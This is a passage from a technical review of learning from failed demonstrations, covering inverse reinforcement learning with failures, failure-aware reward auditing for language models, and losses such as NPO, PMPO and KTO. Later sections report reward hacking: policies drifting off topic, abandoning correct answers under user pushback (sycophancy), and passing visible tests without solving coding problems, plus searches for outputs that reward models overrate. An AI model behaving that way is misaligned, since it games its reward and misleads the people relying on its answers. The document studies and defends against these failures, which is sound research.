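The overlapping scenario is the closest to an ordinary failure, because the failed robots did something right. IRLF still learned to reach the target, since matching the successes took priority. In the complementary scenario, the successes gave no reason to avoid the obstacle, so IRLF had to learn to avoid it from the failures. Gradually lowering λ made training more stable in all three scenarios, though it slowed learning in two of them and slightly lowered the final score in the overlapping one.

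IRLF had more data in these comparisons because it received the failures as well as the same successes. The results therefore show that failures can add information, but not that a failure is worth more than another success. A further test in the contrasting scenario partly addressed this. IRLF remained ahead when the researchers increased the number of starting positions for successes from 5 to 2,000 and kept the number for failures at 5.

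The factory task involved shaping, cleaning, painting and joining two parts, with 512 possible states and ten actions. The good objective gave the most weight to joining the parts. The bad one penalised joining heavily but rewarded cleaning and painting one of the parts, so the failed demonstrations were also partly right. Over 15 runs, IRLF scored higher than the original method on the good objective and lower on the bad one. Its score on the good objective was close to that of the policy that had produced the successes.

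### Data from a real robot

For the last experiment, an expert drove a telepresence robot towards a target while avoiding a person in a socially appropriate way. A motion-capture system recorded 47 such trajectories. For safety, the researchers collected the 59 failures in a simulator, where they deliberately drove the robot into people, made it follow them or stopped it right next to them. They described the situations with 1,401 yes-or-no features of the robot's position and orientation relative to the person and the target.

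Nobody knew the true reward for this task, so the researchers applied the original IRL method to the successes and failures separately and treated the two inferred rewards as the truth. The reward inferred from successes produced human-like trajectories, while the one inferred from failures produced inappropriate ones. The researchers used these rewards to generate new demonstrations, trained both IRL and IRLF on them, and scored the results as before. Over six runs, IRLF did substantially better than IRL on the reward inferred from successes and about equally well on the one inferred from failures.

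This test is more realistic than the grid because the inferred rewards reflect how people drove. But it measures how well IRLF recovers a reward that a closely related method had already inferred using the same features. If the features omitted something that bothers people, such as a sudden change of speed, neither the reward IRLF infers nor the score would reflect it. The researchers did not run the learned policy on a robot, leaving that for future work.

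### Half-spaces from missed grasps

In *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Li and Zhang used unintentional failures. People guided a virtual robot to pick up a cuboid or a mug, and a physics engine determined whether each grasp succeeded. Of 120 attempts with each object, 33 failed with the cuboid and 44 with the mug. The failed attempts usually resembled the successful ones until the last few steps, so they were much more like near misses than the deliberate collisions were.

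Their method, Bayesian IRLF, assigns probabilities to different reward weights. It starts from the fact that an optimal action must be at least as valuable as any alternative. For a reward that is linear in its features, this means

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)) ≥ 0,

where μ(s, a) is the expected total of each feature after taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less, and a′ is an alternative action. Suppose an action leads to 0.5 more of a feature for grip and 0.2 less of a feature for speed than the alternative. The condition is then 0.5w₁ − 0.2w₂ ≥ 0. Weights of 1 and 1 satisfy it, but weights of 1 and 3 do not. Each condition restricts the weights to one side of a boundary, a region known as a half-space.

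Most steps of a missed grasp are fine, so it would be a mistake to reject every reward that makes a failed demonstrator's actions optimal. Xie and colleagues instead compare the boundaries implied by the demonstrated actions with those implied by the current policy's actions. A reward becomes more probable if the boundaries are similar for successes, and less probable if they are similar for failures. The similarity of two boundaries is 1 if they face the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 0 if they face opposite ways. Another term favours rewards that give a high value to all the demonstrated actions, including those from failed attempts.

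The researchers scored the learned behaviour with their own reward function, which gave the most points in the region where successful grasps had ended, fewer in the region they had passed through, and a small penalty elsewhere. When a third of the demonstrations were failures, the error was 0.78% for cuboids and 3.12% for mugs. The best methods that used only successes had errors of 3.65% and 5.77%, but they had fewer demonstrations to learn from and differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of failures.

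Varying the share of failures within the new method is more informative. With the total number of demonstrations held constant, the error for mugs was 3.93% when a fifth of them were failures, 3.12% when a third were, and 5.88% when half were. For both mugs and cuboids, replacing some successes with failures reduced the error, but replacing too many increased it.

### From robots to language models

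The failures in the IRLF experiments were unusually informative because the demonstrators pursued a bad objective or deliberately broke norms. Lee, Choi and Oh argue in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes* that an ordinary failed demonstration may contain desirable behaviour, so it doesn't show exactly what to avoid. They give each demonstrator a proficiency from −1 to +1, where −1 means pursuing the opposite of the expert's reward. On a simulated grid, a mixture of expert and opposite demonstrations produced a more accurate reward than the same number of demonstrations from experts only.

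A language model's failures are rarely the opposite of what people want. Suppose each failed output contains one of 20 equally common faults. Each fault then averages 0.05 in the failures. If it averages 0.02 in the policy's outputs, its weight w_F at λ = 0.5 is −0.06, compared with −1.96 if every failure had contained that fault. Now suppose 70% of the failures are long, compared with 50% of the policy's outputs. Length gets a weight of −0.4, more than six times as large as any real fault's, and the successes would have to correct it. Sorting the failures by fault before fitting the weights would reduce this problem.

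Preference pairs create another difficulty, because the accepted and rejected outputs answer the same prompts. IRLF requires the policy's averages on those prompts to match those of the accepted outputs, which also fixes how far they are from the rejected outputs' averages. Suppose the accepted outputs average 0.1 fabricated citations and the rejected ones 0.9, and the policy averages 0.1 when the total weight on fabricated citations is −2. Changing λ then changes how that total is split between w_F and w_D, but not the total itself. At λ = 0.5, w_F is −1.6 and w_D is −0.4, while at λ = 10 they are −0.08 and −1.92.

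With such data, the failures can speed up training or help choose between rewards that fit the successes equally well, but they cannot change the policy's averages. The main navigation runs seem to have had the same structure, with successes and failures from shared starting positions, so part of their gain may reflect faster training. Failures would have more influence if they came from prompts that had no accepted output. They would also have more influence if they had their own features, which IRLF allows but Shiarlis and colleagues did not test.

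The linear reward is also an obstacle because nobody can list in advance the features that make a letter of condolence good. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018) used a neural network to learn the features from images and applied w_F to them. The failures were the system's own unsuccessful attempts at parts of a task, such as parking a car. Their experiments did not separate the effect of the failures from the effect of the extra human help. For text, Patel and colleagues use a two-part reward linear in a pretrained model's internal representations, but their method finds its failures during training instead of receiving them as labelled data.

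Feature totals also discard the order of events. *TW-CRL* (2025) criticises IRLF for not fully analysing patterns of failure, and uses the timing of states in successful and failed attempts to learn its own reward. Similarly, the total number of wrong steps in a written solution does not show which mistake came first and caused the others.

Finally, IRLF has to recompute the policy after every change to the weights. That was feasible for the robot, which had 837,808 possible states, but a language model would need another round of training or an approximation each time. The entropy term, which rewards randomness, is also unsuitable for text because most random text is gibberish. A developer could replace it with a KL penalty, which would give the same formula for the best policy as in the derivation of DPO.

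## Using a reward model's own mistakes to refine it

In the robotics work, inverse reinforcement learning from failure used a demonstrator's failures as examples of what to avoid. A reward model also fails when it ranks two outputs in the wrong order or gives them nearly equal scores. Patel and colleagues built failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning (FA-IRL) around such cases. To audit a language model, FA-IRL takes its outputs from before and after training and tries to recover the reward that the training taught it. The same group had used ordinary IRL for this in *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), which weighted every observation equally.

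### Pairs from an original and a detoxified model

The researchers used reinforcement learning to make small models of 135 to 410 million parameters less toxic. The reward came from an existing toxicity classifier, so they could compare the recovered reward with the true one. They then gave the original and detoxified versions of each model the same highly toxic prompts and collected 20,000 pairs of outputs per model family, treating the detoxified model's output as the preferred one in every pair.

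These labels record which model wrote an output, not which output is better. If the original model happened to write something harmless, the two outputs may not differ in toxicity. If the detoxified model wrote the more toxic output, the label wrongly marks that output as the better one.

To score an output o, a frozen pretrained network first converts the text into a list of numbers, h(o). The reward is then the sum of two parts:

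R(o) = (θ_D · h(o) + b_D) + (θ_F · h(o) + b_F).

The base part, with weights θ_D, learns from all the pairs. The failure part, with weights θ_F, learns only from the pairs the method flags as failures. Since both parts are linear in the same numbers, their sum is a linear reward with weights θ_D + θ_F. A single set of weights could express the same rewards, but the split lets the researchers penalise large corrections without penalising the rest of the reward. In the experiments they used a two-layer neural network on top of the embeddings, so the linear formula describes the theory better than the models they trained.

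### Flagging failures and giving them more weight

FA-IRL can flag failures with or without true toxicity labels. The self-supervised version, which doesn't use them, computes the gap Δ, the preferred output's score minus the other output's score, and flags the pairs with the smallest gaps, including negative ones. The flagged share started at 20% of pairs and fell to zero over 100 rounds. The version with labels flags a pair if a toxic output has a positive score or a non-toxic one has a negative score.

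Flagged pairs must meet a stricter requirement, which depends on the loss. The max-margin loss is max(0, M − Δ), so it is zero once the gap Δ reaches the margin M. The researchers set M to 0.8 but use a larger margin for flagged pairs. If that margin were 1.6, a flagged pair with a gap of 1.0 would have a loss of 0.6 instead of zero. The max-entropy loss is −log σ(Δ/τ), where τ is a temperature. The researchers set τ to 1, which makes this the Bradley-Terry loss, so the max-entropy baseline amounts to training an ordinary reward model. For flagged pairs, they lower τ or multiply the loss.

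The total loss is

L = L_base + λ L_fail + (λ/2)‖θ_F‖².

The weight λ starts at 10, so the failures dominate early training, and then falls exponentially to keep the model from overfitting to noisy pairs.

The true labels only determine which pairs receive extra weight. If the non-toxic output in a pair scores 3 and the toxic one scores 1, the method flags the pair because the toxic output has a positive score. But the gap of 2 already exceeds a margin of 1.6, so the max-margin loss is zero and flagging the pair has no effect. The constants b_D and b_F cancel in every gap, and no term in the loss moves the zero point.

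### Better classification and lower toxicity

The table shows the results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. F1 combines the share of an evaluator's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen non-toxic output scores higher than a randomly chosen toxic one. STARC measures distance from the true reward, so lower is better.

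| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin, standard | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Max-entropy, standard | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Max-margin, failures from true labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Max-entropy, failures from true labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Max-margin, failures from small gaps | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Max-entropy, failures from small gaps | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

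The self-supervised max-entropy version was the best classifier. On 10,000 human-labeled comments from a separate dataset, its accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 77.0% for the standard max-entropy method. It was right on 1,001 comments that the standard method got wrong, and wrong on 457 that the standard method got right. Its advantage was large for obscene comments, where it alone was right 496 times and the standard method alone was right 89 times, but small for threats, where the figures were 31 and 24.

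Patel and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, to be less toxic. About 6% of its outputs were toxic with the failure-aware reward, 9% with the standard IRL reward and 4% with the true reward. The failure-aware reward closed about three-fifths of the gap between standard IRL and the true reward. In this task, the training data and the test both concerned only toxicity.

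### STARC

A reward function can separate toxic from non-toxic text and still give scores of the wrong size. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces STAndardised Reward Comparison (STARC), a family of distances for comparing whole reward functions. Two reward functions can give very different scores but favour exactly the same behaviour, for instance when one is ten times the other. A STARC distance removes such differences before measuring what remains. Skalse and colleagues proved that this distance gives upper and lower bounds on how much true reward an agent could lose in the worst case by optimising the wrong reward function.

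For single outputs, Patel and colleagues subtract the average from each set of scores, divide each set by the sum of its absolute values, and add up the absolute differences between the two sets. If the true rewards of four outputs are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the recovered rewards are 6, −1, −2 and −3, both sets already average zero. Dividing them by 8 and 12 respectively gives the following values.

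| Output | True reward, standardised | Recovered reward, standardised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.125 | −0.083 | 0.208 |
| C | −0.125 | −0.167 | 0.042 |
| D | −0.375 | −0.250 | 0.125 |

The recovered reward ranks all four outputs correctly, but the distance is still 0.5 because it scores A far above the rest and B, C and D nearly alike. The distance runs from 0, when the two rewards agree completely, to 2, when they are exact opposites. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves the distance, so its version runs from 0 to 1.

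A distance calculated from a sample of outputs covers only that sample, not every possible behaviour as the guarantee about worst-case losses does. A policy that optimises the recovered reward may write text quite unlike that sample. Skalse and colleagues make the same objection to judging a reward by its accuracy on a test set.

### A conflict between the text and the table

In Patel and colleagues' table, the self-supervised versions have STARC distances of 0.822 and 0.850, worse than the 0.709 and 0.686 of the corresponding baselines, although they write that the self-supervised variant has the lowest STARC error and reduces misalignment by up to 24%. Because 0.850 is 24% higher than 0.686, the reported reduction may be an increase with the sign reversed. Only the versions with true labels come closer to the true reward than the baselines, at 0.628 and 0.669. If the scores were normally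 distributed, distances of 0.628, 0.709 and 0.822 would correspond to correlations of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.66 with the true reward.

These numbers are harder to interpret because an appendix to the paper defines STARC differently, as the mean squared error after rescaling the true reward to fit the recovered one. Doubling the recovered scores would quadruple that error. A stricter margin tends to enlarge the scores, so if the table used this formula, the self-supervised versions might look worse partly because their scores are larger.

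If the table is accurate, a likely cause is that a small gap between scores can be correct, since two harmless outputs should score about the same. The self-supervised rule flags such pairs anyway, and the stricter margin pushes their scores apart in whichever direction the label favors. With true labels, the method leaves the pair alone as long as both scores are positive. A further experiment, which varied the share of pairs that set a toxic output against a non-toxic one, fits this explanation. When these toxic/non-toxic pairs were scarce, every method did badly and FA-IRL was sometimes slightly worse than the baselines, but it improved fastest as their share rose.

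Patel and colleagues present FA-IRL as a method that needs no external classifier or supervision. That is true of its classification gains, but judging by the table's figures, a developer who also wants accurate score sizes needs labels. Labelling only the flagged pairs would take less work than labelling all 20,000. At the start of training 4,000 pairs are flagged, though the flagged set changes as the reward does.

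Reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order, whereas a developer who generates several outputs and keeps the best needs only the order. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, widening the score gap between two equally harmless outputs from 0 to 2 would multiply the ratio of their probabilities under the best policy by 7.4. The toxicity results do not show whether this happened, because they come from SmolLM2, while the STARC distances come from Pythia.

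### Do failures shrink the set of possible rewards?

Patel and colleagues support their method with a theorem that failures shrink the set of possible rewards and so reduce non-identifiability. Each pair restricts the weights to one side of a boundary, as in the work on missed grasps. In the max-margin case, weights θ are possible if θ · d ≥ M for every pair, where d is the preferred output's embedding minus the other's and M is the margin. Raising the margin for the failures moves some of the boundaries inwards, which shrinks the set.

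However, the set loses only smaller copies of weights that it keeps. With weights of 1 and 2, a pair whose embeddings differ by 0.4 and 0.2 has a gap of 0.8, which is too small for a margin of 1.6. Weights of 2 and 4 give a gap of 1.6, which satisfies the margin, and they rank every pair of outputs in the same order as weights of 1 and 2. Doubling all the weights doubles every gap, so any ranking that was possible at a margin of 0.8 remains possible at 1.6. Patel and colleagues note in an appendix that a margin "can be rescaled alongside θ".

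The theorem would be informative if the weights had a maximum size. If θ were at most 2 units long and d were 1 unit long, a margin of 0.8 would allow θ to point up to 66° away from d, and a margin of 1.6 only up to 37°. FA-IRL penalises large weights in the failure part, but the penalty shrinks as λ shrinks, and the formula doesn't limit the base weights.

In the theorem for the max-entropy loss, a reward counts as possible if its total loss stays below some threshold. Giving failures more weight raises the loss, so fewer rewards stay below the threshold. But doubling the weight of every pair would also shrink the set of possible rewards, without adding any information. The proof also relies on a false assumption that lowering the temperature τ raises the loss on every failure, when it does so only for wrongly ranked pairs. Halving τ from 1 to 0.5 raises the loss from 1.31 to 2.13 when the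 gap is −1, but lowers it from 0.31 to 0.13 when the gap is +1.

If failures reduced ambiguity, repeated training runs should recover more similar rewards. The researchers report less variation between runs, but in their table the margins of error on the STARC distances are larger for the four failure-aware versions (0.007 to 0.037) than for the baselines (0.002 and 0.003).

FA-IRL may still work because, with noisy data, no linear reward ranks every pair correctly, and putting extra weight on the failures changes which pairs are ranked correctly. Experiments are needed to tell whether the resulting reward is better.

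### When the failure is in the label

A smaller set of possible rewards helps only if the true one is still in it. A reward with two weights can be drawn as an arrow whose direction determines the ranking. If the data allow all directions from 0° to 100° with equal probability and the true direction is 20°, the average error is 34°. A correctly labelled pair that rules out everything above 50° halves the set and lowers the average error to 13°. If the label is reversed, the same pair still halves the set, but it rules out everything below 50°, including the true direction, and raises the average error to 55°.

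The example shows that the distance to the true reward can increase, although Patel and colleagues conclude from the theorem that it cannot. In their appendix, they make a narrower claim about measures that always fall when a set gets smaller, which include volume but not distance to the true reward.

As the reward model improves, wrong labels make up a growing share of its apparent failures, just as they do among a verifier's rejections when the policy improves. If 10% of the labels are wrong, they account for 14% of apparent failures when the reward model judges 60% of pairs correctly, and 68% when it judges 95% correctly. This is a good reason to reduce the failure weight during training, so that failures count for little by the time most of them are labelling errors, and to check late failures by hand.

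### Telling ambiguous pairs from unknown rewards

Outputs can nearly tie either because they are equally good or because the data do not yet show which of several rewards is right. FA-IRL cannot distinguish these cases because it keeps a single estimate of the reward. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights. Its bell-shaped prior, centred on zero, makes very large weights improbable, which provides a soft version of the limit that the theorem lacks.

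A developer with a limited labelling budget should spend it on pairs of outputs for which candidate rewards make confident, opposing predictions. If two equally likely candidates give one pair reward gaps of 0.1 and −0.1, and another pair gaps of 3 and −3, the average gap is zero for both pairs. For the first pair, both candidates predict that raters will split almost evenly, so one more label would provide about 0.002 bits of information about which candidate is right. For the second, each candidate confidently predicts the opposite preference, so a label would provide 0.72 bits.

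Bou and colleagues divided their pairs of original and detoxified outputs into five rounds and updated the distribution after each one, and it narrowed every time. A policy trained on the average reward after round one learned to exploit errors in the reward (reward hacking). It avoided toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and ending abruptly. Policies trained on the rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as a policy trained on the true reward.

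The distribution was also wider for unfamiliar outputs, with a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of an output's reward and the output's distance from the training data. The high correlation is not very surprising, because the variance of a linear reward grows almost automatically with the size of the features. A narrow distribution can also be wrong, since consistent labelling errors would narrow it around the wrong reward.

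### Searching for outputs that a reward model overrates

Existing preference pairs cannot reveal a reward model's mistakes on outputs that nobody has collected, and a policy trained against the model may find those mistakes first. Several teams therefore search for them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write responses that the target reward model scores above average and another reward model scores very low. The policy's reward is the target's score minus a multiple of the other model's score.

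Human judges compared the resulting responses with ordinary ones for three leading reward models, which had 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. The reward models preferred a response that the judges considered worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively. The smallest model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, the middle one to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to text without punctuation.

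The search relies on disagreement between reward models, which is a good sign of failure only when it is large. Among a model's ordinary responses, disagreement had a correlation of −0.05 with quality as measured by a stronger reward model. Among the responses from the search, where disagreement was much greater, the correlation was −0.70. FA-IRL's small gaps are a different kind of uncertainty, but they are probably also a weak sign of failure.

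Bukharin and colleagues then paired each overrated response with an ordinary one, labelled the ordinary one as preferred and retrained the reward model on the enlarged dataset. About 1,000 such pairs worked best, and adding more made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the overrated responses resembled one another. With the retrained reward model, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking began. The reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark hardly changed, rising from 83.3% to 84.0%. The whole procedure took three times as much computing time as ordinary training, and it misses any response that both reward models overrate.

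In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use a single reward model to search for its own errors in both directions. To find good responses that it underrates, they take a policy trained on the preferences and, at each step, choose from its most probable tokens one that lowers the score. To find bad responses that it overrates, they train another policy on reversed preferences and choose tokens that raise the score. They label each response good or bad according to which policy wrote it, assuming that a policy trained to be harmless stays harmless even when the search steers it towards low scores. They checked that assumption with two AI judges, and recommend human labels where a developer can afford them.

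They applied the search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, the reverse of FA-IRL's choice, because earlier work had found that such pairs influence a reward model most. This added about 10% to the dataset. On average, the retrained models handled padding, repetition and misspelt harmful words better, but they handled capital letters slightly worse. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops amount to three and nine more errors.

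### Naming the pattern

Neither search explains why the reward model made its mistakes. A developer who can identify the pattern behind them can write many more examples of it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations for a reward model's scores and tests them by altering the responses. It used 50 scored pairs to produce six candidate patterns, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Fine-tuning on data built from such patterns improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general ability.

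Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that the models still scored long, flattering or overconfident answers too highly, despite years of work on those problems. They could reduce the simpler biases with a linear correction to the model's internal representations, using little labelled data, but this kind of correction did not work well on others.

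### Retraining the reward model or adding a detector

Retraining fixes only the failures that the search has found, and the policy can still learn to exploit others. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared retraining with a detector that stays in place while the policy trains, in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained one model, the Hacker, to find responses that exploit a frozen reward model, and another, the Auditor, to recognise such responses from the reward model's internal activity. During ordinary policy training, the reward R becomes R × A^γ, where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine and γ controls how severe the penalty is. With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. The formula works only for positive rewards, because multiplying a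 negative reward by a fraction would raise it towards zero.

The comparison used the same Hacker outputs for both approaches. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing visible tests without solving the programming problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Gaming |
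|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained on found failures | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with detector | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

Retraining removed most of the added sycophancy but lowered helpfulness by nearly nine points, whereas the detector removed more of it with almost no loss of helpfulness. A detector trained on sycophancy also recognised padding fairly well, but not gaming. The method requires access to the reward model's internal activity, which a developer who rents the model from another company may not have.

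Beigi and colleagues also had to decide which of the Hacker's outputs were failures, because some high-scoring responses deserve their scores. In one sample of high-scoring responses from the sycophancy task, 32 deserved their scores and 74 were exploits, so labelling them all as failures would have been wrong 30% of the time. In the programming task, only 2 of 305 deserved their scores. They counted a response as a failure only if it scored well above the preferred answer and its internal representation in the reward model differed from the rejected answer's in an unusual direction. Without this filter, sycophancy after training was 40.3% instead of 36.4%, and gaming 27.9% instead of 18.4%.

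## Training on accepted and rejected outputs without pairs

DPO trains the policy on pairs of outputs to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected, but many verdicts don't come in pairs. A customer may give a single answer a thumbs-down, or a verifier may mark every solution to a hard problem wrong, leaving no accepted output to pair with. A developer can still train on these verdicts if the training also includes some signal for what the policy should write instead.

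### Lowering the probability of bad text

*Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for reducing repetition in a language model's output. Without this method, when the model always chose its most probable next token, 43% of the short token sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The method adds a loss of −log(1 − p) for each unwanted token, where p is the token's probability. The loss falls from 0.69 when p is 0.5 to 0.01 when p is 0.01, and it is never negative. It was always combined with ordinary training on human text, which showed the model what to write in place of the repeats.

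A blunter method reverses ordinary training by minimising log π(y|x) for each bad output. Cutting an output's probability from 10% to 1% lowers this loss by 2.3, and so does cutting it from one in a billion to one in ten billion, even though the first cut prevents nine bad outputs in every hundred and the second prevents practically none. Because the loss has no lower bound, training keeps reducing the output's probability long after the model has almost stopped producing it, and these changes damage the model's other outputs.

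Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, saw this collapse when they tried to make a 7-billion-parameter Llama model forget biographies of fictitious authors. Its general abilities soon fell to nothing and it wrote gibberish. They replaced the reversed loss with DPO's, minus the preferred output:

L = (2/β) E[ log(1 + (π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))^β) ].

This loss cannot fall below zero, and its push on an output weakens as the output's probability falls. If β is 0.1 and training has halved the probability of every token in a 100-token answer, the push is 0.2% of its initial strength. In a simplified model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the drift from the starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps, whereas under reversed training it grows in proportion to the number of steps. But the loss still gives the model no output to move toward.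 When the model had to forget a tenth of the authors, the only version that passed their test of forgetting and kept most other abilities was also trained on text the model was supposed to remember.

### The reference model without its failures

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, started from the destination. Their method, PMPO, aims for the distribution that remains when all the failures are removed from the reference model. Let f(y) be 1 for a failed output and 0 for an acceptable one, and let F be the reference model's failure rate on prompt x. The target is

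q(y|x) = π₀(y|x)(1 − f(y)) / (1 − F).

Dividing by 1 − F makes the remaining probabilities add up to one. If a model can give four answers with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the first fails, the target probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. The acceptable answers keep their proportions, so the second is still 1.5 times as likely as the third.

To train the policy towards q, one would maximise the average of log π(y|x) over outputs drawn from q. A developer who has only failures cannot draw from q, but can rewrite the average using the definition above:

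(1 − F) E_q[log π(y|x)] = E_π₀[log π(y|x)] − F E_fail[log π(y|x)].

The first average on the right runs over everything the reference model writes, good or bad, and equals −KL(π₀ ‖ π) plus a constant. The second runs over the failures alone. Dividing by F does not change which policy is best for the prompt, so the developer can maximise

−E_fail[log π(y|x)] − (1/F) KL(π₀ ‖ π).

The first term is the reversed loss that made the other models collapse. The second is a KL penalty. Its weight relative to the first term is one divided by the failure rate, so it is 2.5 if 40% of outputs fail and 1.25 if 80% do. The penalty is heavier for a model that mostly succeeds because it has more good behaviour to preserve.

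With four answers A to D, the failure term is −log π(A). Apart from a constant, the penalty with its weight of 2.5 contributes

2.5 × [0.4 log π(A) + 0.3 log π(B) + 0.2 log π(C) + 0.1 log π(D)].

Since 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, the two terms in log π(A) cancel, leaving 0.75 log π(B) + 0.5 log π(C) + 0.25 log π(D). This no longer rewards probability on A, so it is largest when A has probability zero and B, C and D have probabilities in the ratio 3:2:1. The policy therefore learns the right proportions for B, C and D without seeing a label on any of them.

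If the weight β is only 2, a term of −0.2 log π(A) remains, and the policy can increase its objective without limit by making A less likely. If β is 5, the policy still produces some failures but is stable.

| Answer | Verdict | Reference model | Best policy with β = 2.5 | Best policy with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Failed | 0.40 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | Acceptable | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| C | Acceptable | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
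| D | Acceptable | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.125 |

The divergence here is KL(π₀ ‖ π), the reverse of the KL(π ‖ π₀) in the usual penalty. It grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving one of the reference model's answers approaches zero, so it can balance an unbounded push. The usual divergence would be only 0.51 even if the policy's probability of giving A were zero.

### Setting the weight in practice

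Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace 1/F with a single β for all prompts, which is simpler but cannot be right for every prompt. A β of 2.5 removes every failure on a prompt where 40% of outputs fail. On a prompt where 80% fail, the best policy under the same β still fails 67% of the time, and a prompt with a 5% failure rate needs a β of 20 to be safe. Abdolmaleki and colleagues recommend using a larger β when training relies more on failures. In simulated control tasks with half of the actions rejected, training on rejections alone worked only with β above 1, while training on accepted actions alone was insensitive to β.

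If the verdicts are absolute, F falls as the policy improves. A developer who periodically replaces the reference model with the improved policy should therefore expect to raise β.

The derivation also assumes that the reference model produced the failures. Suppose all the failures for a prompt are copies of one answer from another model, and the reference model would write that answer once in a thousand attempts. The terms then cancel only at a β of 1,000. Even when the failures are the reference model's own, a dataset contains only a sample of them, so the terms cancel only approximately.

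Finally, the developer needs a good estimate of the divergence. For language models, Abdolmaleki and colleagues compute it exactly over the whole vocabulary at each token of a sampled output and add up the results. A developer without access to the reference model's token probabilities can estimate the divergence from many unlabelled outputs.

### Robot stacking and Gemma 2B

The robot experiment used unlabelled data in this way. Its dataset was 140,000 recorded episodes of a robot stacking objects. A learned value function labelled the actions in the first 40,000 episodes as accepted or rejected, with only one action for each situation. Imitating all 140,000 episodes provided the estimate of the KL term.

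| Training data and losses | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitate all episodes | 24 |
| Imitate all episodes, plus accepted actions | 26 |
| Accepted actions only | 27 |
| Imitate all episodes, minus rejected actions | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

With imitation alone, the robot copied the bad actions along with the good, and there were too few accepted actions to learn from. Penalising the rejected actions more than tripled the reward because the robot could still learn what to do from the other episodes. The researchers caution that they built the dataset to make this effect strong and that it may be weaker in more natural settings.

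They also trained Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, on 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Gemma wrote four outputs for each prompt, and a reward model labelled the top two as accepted and the bottom two as rejected. Gemma learned from accepted outputs alone and from rejected outputs alone, but it learned fastest from both together. For rejected outputs alone, they again found that a large enough β was essential. Their standard β was 2, which equals 1/F when half of the outputs are rejected.

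GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on new prompts. Partway through training, however, the policy trained on both accepted and rejected outputs began to exploit errors in the reward model, and GPT-4's preference for it weakened. It began doing this sooner than the other policies, as one might expect, since it also raised its score the fastest. The labels were also relative, because two of every four outputs were rejected however good they were. The experiment therefore shows that the loss works without explicit pairs, but does not test it on labels that judge each output on its own.

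### KTO

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, control the push on failures through the shape of the loss. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss matters less. Let r = log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. The loss for one output is

λ₊ [1 − σ(β(r − z))] if accepted, and λ₋ [1 − σ(β(z − r))] if failed.

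The reference point z is an estimate of KL(π ‖ π₀), shared by all the outputs in a batch. If a crude change to the policy raised the probability of accepted outputs but also moved the policy far from the reference model, z would rise too and cancel the gain.

With β = 0.1, z = 0 and λ₋ = 1, a failed output starts with a loss of 0.5. By the time r reaches −50, the loss is 0.007 and its gradient with respect to r is less than 3% of its initial size. The gradient is just as small at r = +50, where the policy makes the failed output much more likely than the reference model does. This limits the effect of some wrong labels, but it also means that KTO can fail to correct a real failure that the policy already produces with high probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and longer training if the policy learns too little.

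One experiment tested whether the levelling-off matters by replacing σ with a straight line, which makes the penalty unbounded again. The score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 6.1. Removing only the reference point instead lowered the score from 52.6 to 49.0.

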